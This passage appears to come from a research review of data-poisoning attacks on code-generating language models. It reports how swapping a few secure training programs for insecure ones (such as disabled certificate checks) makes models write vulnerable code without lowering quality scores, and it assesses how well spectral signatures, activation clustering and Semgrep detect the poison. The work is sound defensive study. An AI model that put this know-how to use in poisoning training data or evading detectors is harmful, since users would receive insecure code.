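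When the corpus grows but the number of poisoned files stays constant, this is less of a problem for methods that score each file against an attack event. The poisoned files' scores need not fall, although more clean files will reach high scores by chance.

### Poisoned programs without a trigger

Backdoored files share a trigger that clean files lack, but some poisoned examples have no trigger. *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues, 2023) introduced the triggerless attack that Improta later studied. In one example, an English description describes a program that sets up an encrypted connection. The secure program checks the server's name and certificate, and the attacker switches off both checks by changing two tokens.

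The researchers combined two security benchmarks into a dataset called PoisonPy, with 823 descriptions of short Python programs. For 255 of the descriptions, it contains both a secure and an insecure program. They used it to train three models:

- **Seq2Seq**, an older type of network that they trained from scratch.
- **CodeBERT**, a pre-trained code model to which they added a component that writes code.
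- **CodeT5+**, a pre-trained code generator with 220 million parameters.

In each experiment, the researchers replaced between 5 and 40 secure programs, or 0.7% to 5.8% of the training data, with insecure ones. They then checked by hand the code the model wrote for 33 or 34 descriptions that invited the same group of vulnerabilities.

Without poisoning, none of the models wrote insecure code for these descriptions. With 20 poisoned programs, CodeT5+ did so for 33% to 41% of them, depending on the group, CodeBERT for 12% to 33% and Seq2Seq for 6% to 9%. The highest rate in any experiment was about 81%. Mistakes that needed only a small change, such as a shorter encryption key, were on average the easiest to teach. Poisoning barely changed how closely the code matched the reference programs. The average similarity score fell from 48.2% to 47.6% for CodeT5+ and rose from 46.0% to 46.6% for CodeBERT,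 so an ordinary quality test would not have revealed the attack.

These experiments cannot show whether the number or the share of poisoned programs matters, because the dataset stayed the same size. There is some reason to expect the share to matter more in triggerless attacks than in backdoor attacks. Training on clean files does not directly counteract a backdoor, because they do not contain the trigger, whereas training on any secure program with a similar description counteracts a triggerless attack. If a model simply reproduced the proportions in its data, it would write insecure code 20% of the time after training on 20 insecure programs and 80 secure ones, but only 2% of the time if there were 980 secure ones. An attacker might then need to poison a large share of the examples on a topic, which would help a defender who inspects one topic at a time.

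### Three detectors against the triggerless attack

Improta extended the dataset to 1,335 descriptions and tested whether existing methods could find the poisoned examples. The training set had 1,200 examples, of which 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% were poisoned. The models were CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5. AST-T5 is a code generator about the same size as CodeT5+ that also uses the syntactic structure of programs. The table gives the F1 scores for spectral signatures and the static analyser Semgrep, and the scores that two trivial strategies would get.

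| Method | 5% poisoned | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, CodeBERT | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Spectral signatures, CodeT5+ | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Spectral signatures, AST-T5 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Semgrep | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Flagging 10% at random | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Flagging everything | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

The best F1 score for spectral signatures was 0.34, practically the same as for flagging every example. Activation clustering did little better, with a best F1 of 0.34 on CodeT5+ and 0.40 on AST-T5, both with 20% of the data poisoned. Results varied widely among the four versions of activation clustering that Improta tried. When the data contained no poison, one version flagged 61% of the examples and another flagged 1%.

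Spectral signatures did poorly partly because of how many examples it flagged. Judging from the published precision and recall, it flagged about 120 of the 1,200 examples in most cases. When 240 examples are poisoned, even a perfect ranking would reach a recall of only 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. The actual ranking was far from perfect. On CodeBERT with 5% poison, its precision was 0.05 and its recall 0.10, the same as expected from random guessing.

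CodeT5+ was the only model on which spectral signatures consistently did better than chance, and F1 rose with the poisoning rate. Recall stayed between 0.21 and 0.28, and precision was always two to three times the poisoning rate, so F1 rose mainly because more of the data was poisoned, as it did with Semgrep. Improta instead interprets the rise as a sign that the filter works better when it has more poisoned examples to learn from.

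The choice of representation also put the filter at a disadvantage. All three models have an encoder, which reads the description, and a decoder, which writes the program. Improta took the representations from the encoder. Since the attacker changes only the program, the encoder receives the same input for a poisoned example and its secure counterpart. The filter could still have detected that the poisoned examples covered security-related tasks, but it had no direct access to the insecure code. A representation taken from the decoder while it processes the program might have worked better.

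CodeBERT's results are especially hard to interpret because the model had barely learned to write code. Its outputs scored only 10% for similarity to the reference programs, compared with about 46% in the study by Cotroneo and colleagues. Improta attributes this to CodeBERT's design, but the earlier study had used the same model successfully, so the cause may be a training problem or the harder dataset. A model that cannot write the requested programs has probably not learned to insert the insecure code either. Improta does not report how often any of the three models wrote insecure code, so it is unclear how well the attack worked when the filters missed the poisoned examples.

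### Looking for the flaw itself

Semgrep did best at every poisoning rate because it looks for insecure code directly. This avoids part of the problem that Khaddaj and colleagues describe. Nobody can say whether a picture of a cat in a hat belongs in a dataset, but a program that skips certificate checks is usually unsafe, so a defender can remove it without knowing whether an attacker or a careless programmer wrote it.

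Semgrep still missed about two fifths of the poisoned programs, and some of its detections may have depended on the program's subject. It raised 91 false alarms on the clean dataset but only 38 when 20% of the data was poisoned. If each poisoned program replaced its own secure counterpart, 53 of those 240 secure programs, or 22%, had caused false alarms. The rate among the remaining 960 clean programs was 4%. Semgrep therefore appears to have had trouble telling secure from insecure code in the tasks the attacker had targeted.

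The test may also have been easier than a real search. The original benchmarks drew partly on the documentation of other static analysers and on a public catalogue of known weaknesses, so many of the insecure programs are textbook cases. Improta's attacker did not try to hide the flaw. In the jinja2 case, where most of the attacks used some disguise, CodeQL missed between about half and all of the poisoned files.

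Improta cites SPECTRE and the clustering tracer by Shan and colleagues but tested neither. SPECTRE would have had the same difficulty as spectral signatures if it had used the encoder's representations. The clustering tracer might have done better, because it could start from an insecure program the model had written, and its gradients depend on the programs in the training data as well as the descriptions. However, the programs averaged fewer than 50 tokens. Two changed tokens make up at least 4% of a program that short, whereas the five poisoned tokens in the earlier example made up 0.5% of a 1,000-token file. Success on these programs would therefore not show that the tracer could find the same change in a full source file.
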